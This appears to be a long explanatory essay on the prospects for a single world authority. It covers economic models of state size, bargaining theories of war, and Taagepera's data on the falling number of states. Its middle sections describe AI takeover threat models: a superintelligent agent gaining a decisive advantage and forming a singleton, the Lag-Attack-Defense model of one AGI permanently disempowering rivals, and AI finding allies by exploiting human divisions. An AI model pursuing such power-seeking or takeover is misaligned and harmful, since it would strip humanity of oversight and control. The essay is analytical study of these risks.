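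The nineteenth century does not fit a simple rule that trade divides states. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura count 125 sovereign states in 1820 and only 54 in 1914, after the first wave of globalisation. Trade then collapsed, and the number rose to 76 by 1949. The number of states has grown along with trade only since then. This may be because growing trade makes borders more costly, and states can respond either by merging or by signing treaties that make the borders easier to cross. Merger leads toward a single authority (level 4), while treaties lead toward enforced agreements between independent powers (level 3). *Public Goods in Trade* (Casella and Feinstein, 2002) also finds no steady movement toward common institutions, because trading partners in its model need to share a jurisdiction only when markets are of intermediate size.

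War makes larger states more valuable, because their people deal with fewer foreigners and pay less per head for defence. Let p be the chance that two people from different states come into conflict when they deal with each other, and e the resources each has at stake. Alesina and Spolaore find that voters settle on about √((g − pe)/2K) states. With K = 1 and g = 100, raising pe from 0 to 50 cuts the number of states from seven to five. With the same K and g, voters would keep a world state, which would need no defence, together if pe were at least 96.

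In this model, therefore, states break up when the risk of conflict falls. Alesina and Spolaore think this fits what happened after the Cold War, although they built the model with those events in view. They also show that a lower risk of conflict can lead to more actual conflict. If a world state is only just holding together, a slight fall in the danger that its parts would fight once separated leads voters to split it in two. Half of all dealings are then between foreigners and carry some risk of conflict, whereas before the split none did.

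International law can have a similar effect. Spolaore and Alesina (2005) find that better-defined property rights between states may lead countries to break up and increase the number of local conflicts. If law protects small states, their citizens have less need to belong to a large one.

### Common dangers and changing preferences

Global problems, however, give states a reason to unite. Spolaore (2015) notes that a larger jurisdiction can take account of effects that cross regional borders and can insure its regions against disasters and economic crises. Pandemics and climate change affect the whole world. Free trade is no substitute for a larger jurisdiction here, since a small state cannot import a stable climate as it would import steel.

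Contact might also reduce g by making people want similar things from government. Spolaore stresses that preferences and identities change over time, partly in response to borders and public policy. Religion once did much to determine the borders in the Low Countries, but that division has faded, and the main divisions in Belgian politics are now over language and economics.

More similar preferences would not necessarily bring peace either. Studies that Spolaore reviews link cultural distance to civil conflict and secession, but wars between states are more likely when their populations are closely related. He attributes the difference to what the groups are fighting over. Everyone in a state has to live under the same government, so groups with different values fight to control it. States can fight over land whatever their values, and a conqueror can more easily rule people who are similar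 to its own. Converging preferences could therefore make both voluntary union and conquest easier.

A large state can also try to reduce g by giving its regions autonomy. In the 1920s, the Soviet government drew the borders of its Central Asian republics largely along national lines. According to research that Spolaore reports, these republics had less ethnic conflict and fewer revolts against the central government than north-east Kazakhstan, where the government gave European settlers no autonomy. The Soviet Union later broke up into its fifteen republics. Spolaore leaves open whether the policy that helped the government keep control in the short run made a breakup more likely in the long run. A world republic that gave its regions broad powers would also risk a later breakup.

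### Agreement without a ruler

Independent states that want to keep an agreement need a substitute for a court, and repeated dealings can sometimes provide one. In the earlier example, two states decide whether to build a weapon. Each gains 1 if it builds and loses 3 if its rival builds, so both end at −2 if both build. Suppose they face this choice every year. Each refrains as long as the other does, but after any breach both build every year from then on.

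Let d be the value a state places on a gain next year, as a fraction of the value it places on the same gain now. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later year, and those losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ 1/3, so a state needs little patience to keep it. At d = 0.9, a state that breaks the agreement gains 1 and loses 18 in present value.

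Secrecy makes the condition much harder to meet. If a breach stays hidden for T years, the cheat collects 1 each year and the condition becomes d^T ≥ 1/3. With five years of secrecy, d must be at least 0.80, and with ten years about 0.90. The victim's chance of still being able to retaliate also matters. A state with d = 0.9 that thinks its rival has only a 30 per cent chance of being able to respond next year has an effective d of 0.27, and will cheat. If building the weapon would disarm the rival for good, no retaliation would follow. A more patient state would then be more tempted to cheat, because it would place more value on the many years of dominance ahead.

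The calculation shows that an agreement can hold, but not that one will arise. If each state expects the other to build every year, each does best by building too, so the arms race is also stable. With many states, at least one must also accept the losses that come from punishing a cheat.

Groups sometimes make and enforce agreements without a ruler. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* recounts a case from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot each day, and did the monitoring and enforcement themselves. But they had advantages that great powers lack. A fisher who took someone else's spot was easy to see and could not destroy the rest of the fleet, and the Turkish state had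 authority over all of them.

### Why rational states may still fight

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both.

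The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such a deal may still fail, and Assadi draws on his argument to ask whether future technology could help. One obstacle is private information. If the first state believes its chance of winning is 75 per cent and the second puts that chance at only 40 per cent, the first will demand at least 65 and the second at least 50, which is more than the 100 they have to divide. Telling each other the truth may not help, because both have reason to bluff and proof can be dangerous to give. The United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy.

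The other obstacle is the commitment problem. Suppose both states accept the 60 per cent figure and divide the territory 60 to 40. The extra resources then raise the first state's chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent, and it demands more. The second state can then expect to keep only 10 to 30. It may do just as well to fight at the outset, when war is worth 30 to it, leaving aside what it enjoys in the meantime under the deal. Both states would be better off if the first could bind itself to stop at 60.

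Parties could make a deal even over something that cannot be divided, such as a throne, by drawing lots with odds of 60 to 40. Miscalculation is harder to deal with. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had known they were starting a total war. Tools that predict consequences and handle complex negotiations could therefore prevent some wars even if states stayed as secretive as they are now.

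### Could technology make promises reliable?

Current lie detection methods are not reliable, but Assadi thinks a reliable one would help leaders show how determined they are. Even a perfect method would only reveal what a leader intends today, and the leader could later change their mind or lose office. So it would help more with the problem of private information than with the commitment problem.

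Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a state could use them to release only the information needed for a bargain. But the proof shows only that a statement follows from certain data, and somebody still has to check that the data match the physical world.

A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it can be to verify a disarmament agreement. In its scenario, two states had agreed to check each other's warheads before dismantling them, using a device that would measure each object and report only "yes" or "no" to protect design secrets. Contestants had to write software for the device that cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winning program changed how many bytes of data the device analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state could then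 get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal proofs of correctness, but people could still misinterpret what such a proof had established.

Assadi discusses a possible solution to the commitment problem. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that states joining an environmental treaty deposit money in advance and lose it if they break the rules. In the weapon example, a deposit of 2 would remove the gain from building the weapon, as a fine of 2 would, but nobody would have to collect it from an armed state. Somebody would still have to hold the money and decide whether a state had broken the treaty. The deposit also has to be larger than the gain from cheating, and few states would hand over enough to outweigh permanent military dominance. Cryptographic escrow services could hold deposits without a bank or government,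 but at present their main users are criminals. States might also build machines together to enforce their treaties, though each would have to be sure the others had not sabotaged the design.

Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour openness over deception. If it does, it would most directly strengthen level 3. Quick detection shortens the period in which a cheater benefits. In the repeated game, cutting that period from ten years to one lowers the patience required from about 0.90 to 1/3. For many problems, this could make a final authority unnecessary. Assadi treats strong coordination between independent powers as an alternative to world government. Either could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A strong advantage for defence could also prevent it by letting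 groups ignore their competitors.

The same commitment tools that make treaties more attractive would also make a world state easier to found. If a central government could bind itself to compensate outlying regions, they would have one less reason to leave, and small states could join without fearing that large ones would later rewrite the terms. None of these tools compels a state to take part, and a state that expects to overtake all its rivals has the least reason to open its laboratories or put down a deposit.

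## Models of one actor overtaking all the others

An actor strong enough to overtake all its rivals could unite the world without their consent. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how this might happen. The actor is usually a project to build advanced AI, which would have to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and then choose to use it to form a singleton. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises the relevant chapter for an online reading group.

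### From a technical lead to a singleton

Leads in technology are usually short. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead matters more if the takeoff, Bostrom's term for AI's rise from roughly human level to superintelligence, is very fast. If the takeoff lasts decades, a rival six months behind will have nearly the same technology throughout, but if it lasts a week, the leader will finish before the rival starts.

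A takeoff of intermediate length could also be decisive if it speeds up. Bostrom imagines one that takes a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. It then needs only three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A rival that started six months later would still be three months short of the crossover point when the leader finished.

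The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the opposing view in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary. He argues that new technologies usually spread because inventors gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A small group with better technology will also progress more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its lead makes up for its small size. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He finds such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

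One reader replied that this standard is too high, since a project might only need to overpower the world's armies. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that a firm that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized. Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each arrived with a few hundred men and defeated an empire of millions. Disease and local allies accounted for much of their success. An AI system might also find allies by exploiting divisions among its opponents, so a would-be conqueror need not be stronger than everyone else combined.

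Even an extremely capable AI might give nobody a decisive advantage. KatjaGrace points out that an AI program could do more than the rest of humanity combined while its copies worked for many different owners. Most technologies end up distributed this way. For a singleton to form, the copies would have to act together, either because one owner controlled them or because they shared goals of their own.

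A project with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. It is doubtful whether it could have, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Bostrom lists other reasons people hold back, including moral rules, the burden of conquest and reluctance to risk everything. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could then exclude the other 15.

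Bostrom thinks these considerations would restrain a superintelligent AI much less. It might value the last galaxy it acquired as much as the first, and a single unified agent has no fellow conspirators. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) objects that an AI with several objectives might not find world domination the best way to meet them. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect a singleton if developers build an ambitious, unified agent that gets far enough ahead, but it cannot show that they will.

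### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a simple model of the race between a leader and a follower. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI systems with broad abilities that plan strategically and seek power. Assuming at least one AGI exists, they ask how likely a unipolar outcome is, in which one AGI defeats all the others. If several survive, the outcome is multipolar.

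The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its goals and able to mount an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AGI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival.
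- Defence time (DT) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

If the first AGI begins its takeoff at time zero, it can attack at TT + AT. The second can complete its defence at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels out, leaving AT < LT + DT. A takeoff of a week and one of ten years give the same result if the other three times are the same.

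This conflicts with Bostrom's example of the year-long takeoff, where the leader wins because progress speeds up. The results differ because an attack in the model succeeds if the victim has not completed its defence and fails otherwise, however much more capable the attacker is. If greater capability raised the chance of success, the shape of the takeoff would matter again. The cancellation also requires both systems to take off at the same speed. A rival that copied the leader's methods and finished its takeoff two months faster would make up two months of lag.

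Anything that slows both attack and defence without changing the lag between projects makes a multipolar outcome more likely. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50, and the defender starts 51 units late, so the attacker wins by one unit. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attacker needs 150 units, but the defender is ready after 126. Conversely, if AI made both much faster but the second project still started months late, the leader would usually win.

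### How likely is a unipolar outcome in the model?

Nobody can yet measure these times, but a rough judgement about which is longest can be enough to set a lower bound. The leader certainly wins if defence takes longer than attack or the lag is longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. This person might assign the following probabilities.

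| Order of the three times, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The four unipolar rows add up to 0.92. The probability of a unipolar outcome is at least that high, because in the last two rows attack takes longer than either lag or defence alone but may still take less time than both together. The calculation illustrates the method, and the high figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that the second project is months behind.

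Probability distributions for the three times determine the probability of a unipolar outcome. The following example is not from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. Suppose that attack takes 30 days on average, defence 20 and lag 5, and that the times are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 days. The outcome is unipolar if DT + LT − AT is positive. This quantity has a mean of −5 days and a standard deviation of √75, or about 8.7 days, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 28 per cent. If the average lag is 15 days instead of 5, the probability is about 72 per cent.

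Ten extra days of lag thus make a fairly unlikely outcome likely. With the 15-day lag, ranking the three times would give a lower bound of less than 10 per cent, because attack usually takes longer than either defence or lag. A low bound from this method is therefore not evidence that several powers will survive.

How long attack takes compared with defence is also uncertain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. After the defender repairs theirs, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker's is still open. But a defender who finds and repairs all 100 is safe, so heavy investment can shift the advantage to defence. If developers repaired most flaws before releasing a system, part of its defence would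 already be in place.

### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed?

The basic model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four formally and discuss the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles: only the leader can attack and only the follower can defend | Little, because a follower that attacks risks being hit first |
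| Automatic behaviour: each acts as soon as it can | The leader attacks only if the expected gain is worth the risk |
| Positional awareness: each knows who is ahead | Both have more reason to defend |
| Two agents | The leader must defeat every rival, so a unipolar outcome becomes less likely |
| Deterministic outcomes: an attack always works against an undefended rival and never against a defended one | Relative capability, and hence the shape of the takeoff, can matter |
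| One round of action | Unknown, since this needs a model of repeated conflict |
| Private deliberation: neither knows what the other has decided | The leader must consider how its attack would change the follower's choice |
| Conflict is unavoidable: bargaining cannot prevent it | Gains from trade may persuade the leader to leave its rival alone |

Once the leader can choose whether to attack, the penalty for failure matters a great deal. Let V be the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack, and N the value of not attacking. It should attack if its chance of winning is greater than (N − F)/(V − F). If victory is worth 100, not attacking 60 and a failed attack 50, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, the leader needs a chance above 80 per cent.

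More rivals also help to preserve a multipolar world. If a leader had a 92 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, it would have only a 43 per cent chance of beating them all. The results probably would not be independent, because ten systems built in the same way might share a weakness, and one method of attack could then defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that differences between the systems matter as well as their number.

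Uncertainty about who is ahead discourages attack, since a system that is behind may lose everything while preparing to attack. Fearon, by contrast, argues that private information can cause wars by preventing a bargain. The two results are compatible because the model assumes that no bargain is possible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend that assumption by noting that the leader would still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions. If the parties could make binding promises, however, much of the pressure toward a unipolar outcome would disappear.

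A unipolar outcome is also not necessarily a singleton, because an AI system that has defeated its AI rivals may still face armed states that can destroy its computers or cut off its power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between an AGI and humanity would look more like a conventional war and would need a different model.

### When does a small lead become a large one?

A six-month lead can give one actor a small or an enormous advantage in capability, depending mainly on how long an AI system takes to double its capability through recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. If the doubling time is D and the lead is L, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, it is 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month, but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubles once a year.

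This also depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much a more capable system can speed up further progress. The table below compares three simple growth processes. In each, both projects start at a capability of 1, and the follower starts six months after the leader.

| Effect of capability on further progress | Growth per month at capability C | The leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
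| Each gain makes the next proportional gain harder | √C | 3.1 times after one year, 1.2 times after five |
| Proportional growth stays the same | Capability doubles every three months | 4 times throughout |
| Each gain makes the next proportional gain easier | C²/12 | 7 times after 11 months, then rising steeply toward month 12 |

The third process would reach infinity after twelve months, so some physical limit would have to stop it earlier, but the leader might dominate before reaching that limit. Under the first process, the follower almost catches up in relative terms even though neither project stops improving. Self-improvement therefore gives a decisive lead only if it is fast compared with the gap between projects and its returns don't fall too quickly.

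Physical work may slow AI self-improvement. If each new system takes three to six months to train, a project with a six-month lead can complete only one or two rounds before its rival reaches the same starting point. New chips and power stations can take even longer. An AI that could learn new methods without training a successor, or improve the software around its core model, might avoid some of these delays. No one can yet observe how fast a fully automated process would improve itself, though people can measure the current leads between AI developers.

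The leader must also turn capability into power before the others catch up, and even one far more intelligent than its rivals could run out of time. A cyberattack on a rival's computers might take days, and a small, hidden error in the rival's training could delay it for much longer, giving the leader more time. Winning political influence may take years because elections are infrequent. Buying most of the world's computing power would require a great deal of money and alert everyone else.

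Wu illustrates this delay with nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. Wu adds that competitors need only enough power to resist the leader, even if they cannot match all its abilities. That would help them a good deal if defence took few resources, though a rival that had not noticed the breakthrough might not start preparing in time.

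### Could one state outgrow the rest?

The actor that pulls ahead could also be a state with a faster-growing economy. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that already has 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to something like 95 per cent.

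A country with 15 per cent of world output would need a larger acceleration than Britain's to reach 95 per cent. For Britain's share to rise as it did, its economy had to grow about 17 times as much as the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take the country from 15 per cent to about 76 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, it would have to grow about 108 times as much as the rest. Three-quarters of world output might still be enough for conquest if the remaining countries could not defend themselves.

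A country could also pull ahead without any acceleration if its rivals stagnated for long enough. But several countries might speed up at nearly the same time. Kokotajlo (2019) argues that even a slow takeoff could give one actor a decisive advantage, but concedes that no single nation gained one in the Industrial Revolution. A few nations gained much of the world's power, but they always kept each other in check.

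Economic size is an unreliable guide to military power. Assadi observes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. New technology could quickly change the military balance. If only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world with no change in its share of economic output. If everyone could block them, the country with the strongest conventional forces might gain the most.

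### Assadi's three barriers

Even if nobody overtakes the others, competition could still bring about the evolutionary future that Assadi describes. He gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies grew and gradually displaced hunter-gatherers. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but no one could choose for humanity as a whole, and a band that refused to farm risked losing its land to people who did.

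His three barriers to such a future are a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, for instance, had a defensive advantage over farming societies until ships could reach them.

He then turns the barriers into a calculation:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

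Suppose someone gives a world government a 40 per cent chance of forming, strong coordination a 40 per cent chance if it does not, and a strong defensive advantage a 40 per cent chance if both are absent. The probability that all three are absent is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of a world government and gave each of the other two barriers a 50 per cent chance would get 2.5 per cent. Assadi argues that a person needs very confident beliefs about at least some of these barriers to dismiss an evolutionary future, but he does not defend any particular estimate.

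The product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three barriers are absent. The true probability may be higher, because a barrier makes it possible to resist competition but does not ensure that anybody will. A world government might leave harmful competition alone, or collapse. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have governed for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life. He also adjusts for the chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If that chance is 10 per cent, the estimate falls from 22 per cent to about 19.

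The premise that competition would take over if all three barriers were absent is open to doubt, because some constitutions and religions have shaped events for centuries although they do not seem to be the most competitive arrangements available. Assadi replies that technology has recently changed too fast for competition to weed out less successful practices, but that competition may have time to do so if technological change slows. If a person thinks the premise has only an 80 per cent chance of holding when the barriers are absent, the lower bound in the first example falls from about 22 to 17 per cent.

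The calculation separates futures that could all be called "polycentric". In the first example, the 60 per cent chance that no world government forms consists of a 24 per cent chance of strong coordination, a 14 per cent chance that defence protects independent groups, and a 22 per cent chance that none of the barriers exists. Evidence against a singleton is therefore not by itself evidence that blind competition will shape the future.

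### How far can one authority reach?

Space may protect independent groups much as the sea once protected the Andaman Islanders. Assadi mentions that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies unable to affect each other. Distance would make government difficult long before then. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and roughly 100,000 years to cross our galaxy.

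Military force would travel more slowly than news. Suppose a colony ten light-years away rebels, and the central authority sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light. News takes ten years to arrive, and the ships take another hundred. If the colony's economy grows at 2 per cent a year, it will be about nine times as large by the time the ships arrive. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the distance adds 110 years to the attack time, and the outcome depends on whether the colony can complete a defence in that period.

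*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what might happen if nobody governed space colonization. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that unclaimed star systems go to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that colonization has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

Suppose that each frontier colony launches enough ships to found two new colonies on average. Another colony could launch earlier, with fewer resources, and found only one. Its descendants would not multiply, but they would move ahead of the others. In the long run, colonists at the frontier must therefore travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, and on average only one ship from each colony survives to found another. Colonists who preferred to stay and enjoy their resources would fall behind. This is a clear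 example of an evolutionary future because no authority decides how fast anyone expands.

The result would not hold if someone could enforce property rights in empty star systems, but Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard when the leading ships travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In an email exchange in March 1998, he explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. His correspondent Wei Dai concluded that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Dai also suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

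Selection also needs many generations to have much effect, as *Space races* points out in response to Hanson. If colonists cross our galaxy in hops of ten light-years, they go through about 10,000 generations. But according to *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an earlier proposal was for a single solar system to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then send copies of itself to every star in its galaxy. That takes only about two generations, so faster variants have little opportunity to evolve. *Space races* allows that internal competition might still change the colonists' strategies.

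### Loyal agents in place of messages

An authority that could not send orders in time might send agents, probably AI systems, that already knew what it wanted. Assadi argues that AGI might keep its goals longer than human officials do because it need not age or die, can copy itself, and can use error correction to protect a record of its goals. If the goals drifted anyway, it might be possible to restore an earlier version. A loyal agent in every star system would also solve Dai's problem, since enforcers would already be there when someone broke the rules.

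Such agents would have to stay loyal through many generations of copying. If each generation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unnoticed change in its goals, the chance of the goals staying unchanged would be 99.98 per cent after two generations but only about 37 per cent after 10,000. Errors might also be correlated, because every copy would inherit any mistake in the original, and such a mistake may be hard to detect. Assadi warns that if future AI systems resemble scaled-up versions of today's, their workings may be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us.

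Identical goals would not guarantee coordinated action either. Two agents might claim the same star because neither had heard of the other's plan. Their makers could give them a rule for such cases in advance, such as giving priority to the nearer colony, but could not foresee every case. A new discovery might lead agents in different places to interpret the same goal in incompatible ways, and each might act on its own interpretation for centuries before they could compare conclusions.

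Whether these agents would form a singleton depends on what happens when one of them changes sides. If its neighbours can contain it, a common authority could survive without a functioning capital, much like Bostrom's universal moral code. If defence is too strong for them to remove it, the rebel system stays independent, though its neighbours may be just as safe from it. The agents would also have to leave before anyone else, or be able to overtake those who had already left. Hanson (2008) argues that behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If independent colonists have already left at close to the highest possible speed, an authority that forms later on Earth may never catch them.

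## Five thousand years of data on the number and size of states

Over thousands of years, political units have become fewer and larger. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and people have since added multinational organisations, regional alliances and international governance bodies. Bostrom extrapolates this trend and gives it as one reason to expect a singleton.

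He cites *Nonzero* (1999), a book by the journalist Robert Wright, for the history. The title refers to non-zero-sum games, in which one party's gain need not be another's loss. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cosmic History of Globalization* (2001), a summary of a talk by Wright, reports his argument that as people took up more complex activities, they had to cooperate in more complex ways, which opened up further gains from cooperation. Wright therefore thinks globalisation was "in the cards". The Wilson Quarterly's *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of the book, describes some form of global governance as the logical outcome of this process but adds that Wright is not arguing for world government.

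The early steps in Bostrom's list, such as villages losing their independence to a chiefdom, put larger and larger areas under a single top-level authority (level 4). The recent steps, such as alliances, are mostly agreements between powers that remain independent (level 3). Long data series on the number and size of states can test only the first kind of growth.

### The effective number of states

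A plain count of states gives Monaco the same weight as Russia. The effective number of states corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of total area or population. If three states hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the land, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the effective number is about 2.6. If the smallest state then broke into twenty equal pieces, the plain count would rise from 3 to 22, but the effective number only to about 2.9.

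The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997) calculated this number for the past five thousand years in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*. To have one definition that worked for both ancient Egypt and modern Canada, he counted each coloured patch in historical atlases as a state. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) describes how he traced the borders with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an irregular outline. He compared each state's area with that of all the dry land outside Antarctica, about 133 million square kilometres. Where an atlas showed no state, he assumed the land belonged to small groups, some perhaps no larger than a family.

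By area, the effective number of states fell from close to a million to 24 in 1995, and by population it fell from about a thousand to 15. The population figures are lower because large states tend to form where many people already live.

### When would the trend reach a single state?

Taagepera expected the number of states by area and the number by population to fall by a constant percentage each year and to reach one at the same time, since a state that held all the land would also hold all the people. He reasoned that the number by population must lie between one and the number by area. When these limits are so far apart, their geometric mean is a natural guess, and here that is the square root of the number by area. A million states by area and a thousand by population fit this rule exactly. In 1995 the number by area was 24, so the rule gives about 5, but the number by population was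 15.

His best curves reach one state around the year 3800 by area and around 4300 by population. A joint version that obeys the square-root rule gives 3982. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, move these dates to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. When they also use the size of the largest state, the combined estimate is about 4600.

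One can check the dates using only the endpoints from 1997 and asking how long each number took to halve.

| | By area | By population |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number about 5,000 years ago | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Effective number in 1995 | 24 | 15 |
| Halvings so far | 15.3 | 6.1 |
| Years per halving | 326 | 825 |
| Halvings left before one state | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Single state at the same rate | about 3500 | about 5200 |
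| Taagepera's 1997 curve | about 3800 | about 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok's 2024 estimate | about 3700 | about 5000 |

The rough check comes within about two centuries of the 2024 dates. It differs most from the 1997 population curve, which puts the effective number of states in 1995 at about 6 instead of 15. That curve passed 15 around the year 900, so the world's population is divided among states about as much as the trend predicts for eleven centuries ago.

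The starting figure is also a guess. Taagepera assumed that each group of hunters or villagers controlled about 100 square kilometres, which gives 1.3 million groups of about ten people. He thinks the effective number could have been as low as 100,000. With that figure, the endpoint calculated from area is about 3900 instead of 3500.

Even if the trend continues, the date of a single world state is very uncertain. All the area figures lie within a factor of ten of Taagepera's curve, and at his rate of decline a factor of ten corresponds to about 1,200 years in either direction. The number of states could fall to one briefly around 2600 or stay above one until about 5000. Taagepera concludes that a world state in the next six centuries is highly unlikely, and he recommends extrapolating "very skeptically". Taagepera and Nemčok warn against treating projections as predictions.

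Other forecasters have predicted much earlier dates. Taagepera reports that Raoul Naroll, writing in 1967, estimated an even chance of a world state by 2200. Naroll assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. In 1973, L. A. Marano projected the area of the largest empire forward and arrived at a date of about 3500.

*Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) coded 289 archaeological traditions and also found that political integration had increased, so the long trend is probably not just a product of how atlases draw borders. But the trend alone doesn't tell us why states grew, and a reliable forecast needs good reasons to think that the cause will continue.

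### Carneiro's explanation

In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimates that the number of independent political units peaked around 1500 BC at about half a million, most of them villages, and had fallen to 193 by the time he spoke. His somewhat different 1978 figures, which Taagepera reports, start at under 200,000 units around 9000 BC and peak at 600,000 around 1000 BC. The number therefore rose for thousands of years, because villages grew and split faster than larger units absorbed them.

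In 1978 Carneiro projected that the world would be a single political unit by about 2300. That date is hard to reconcile with his later counts, in which the number of political units falls from half a million to 193 in about 3,500 years. This means the number halved every 309 years on average, and at that rate it would reach one around 4350. To reach one by 2300, it would have to halve every 39 years. In an interview published with the lecture, Carneiro calls the trend irresistible but says a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

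Carneiro did fieldwork among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who got more food from each unit of land and each hour of labour than the Inca did. Yet the Kuikuru lived in an independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca had an empire of some ten million. He concluded that a food surplus could not be enough to produce a state. War could not be enough either, because villages in Amazonia also fought each other.

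He argues that the difference arose because the losers in Amazonia could move away, clear another piece of forest and live about as well as before. In Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys with desert on either side, mountains at one end and the sea at the other. Once a valley filled up, defeated villages had to stay and submit. Chiefdoms formed, stronger chiefdoms conquered weaker ones, and some valleys became kingdoms. Carneiro finds similar barriers around the early states of the Nile, Mesopotamia and the Valley of Mexico. Without such barriers, as in the Maya lowlands, he thinks crowding by neighbours had the same effect but took longer.

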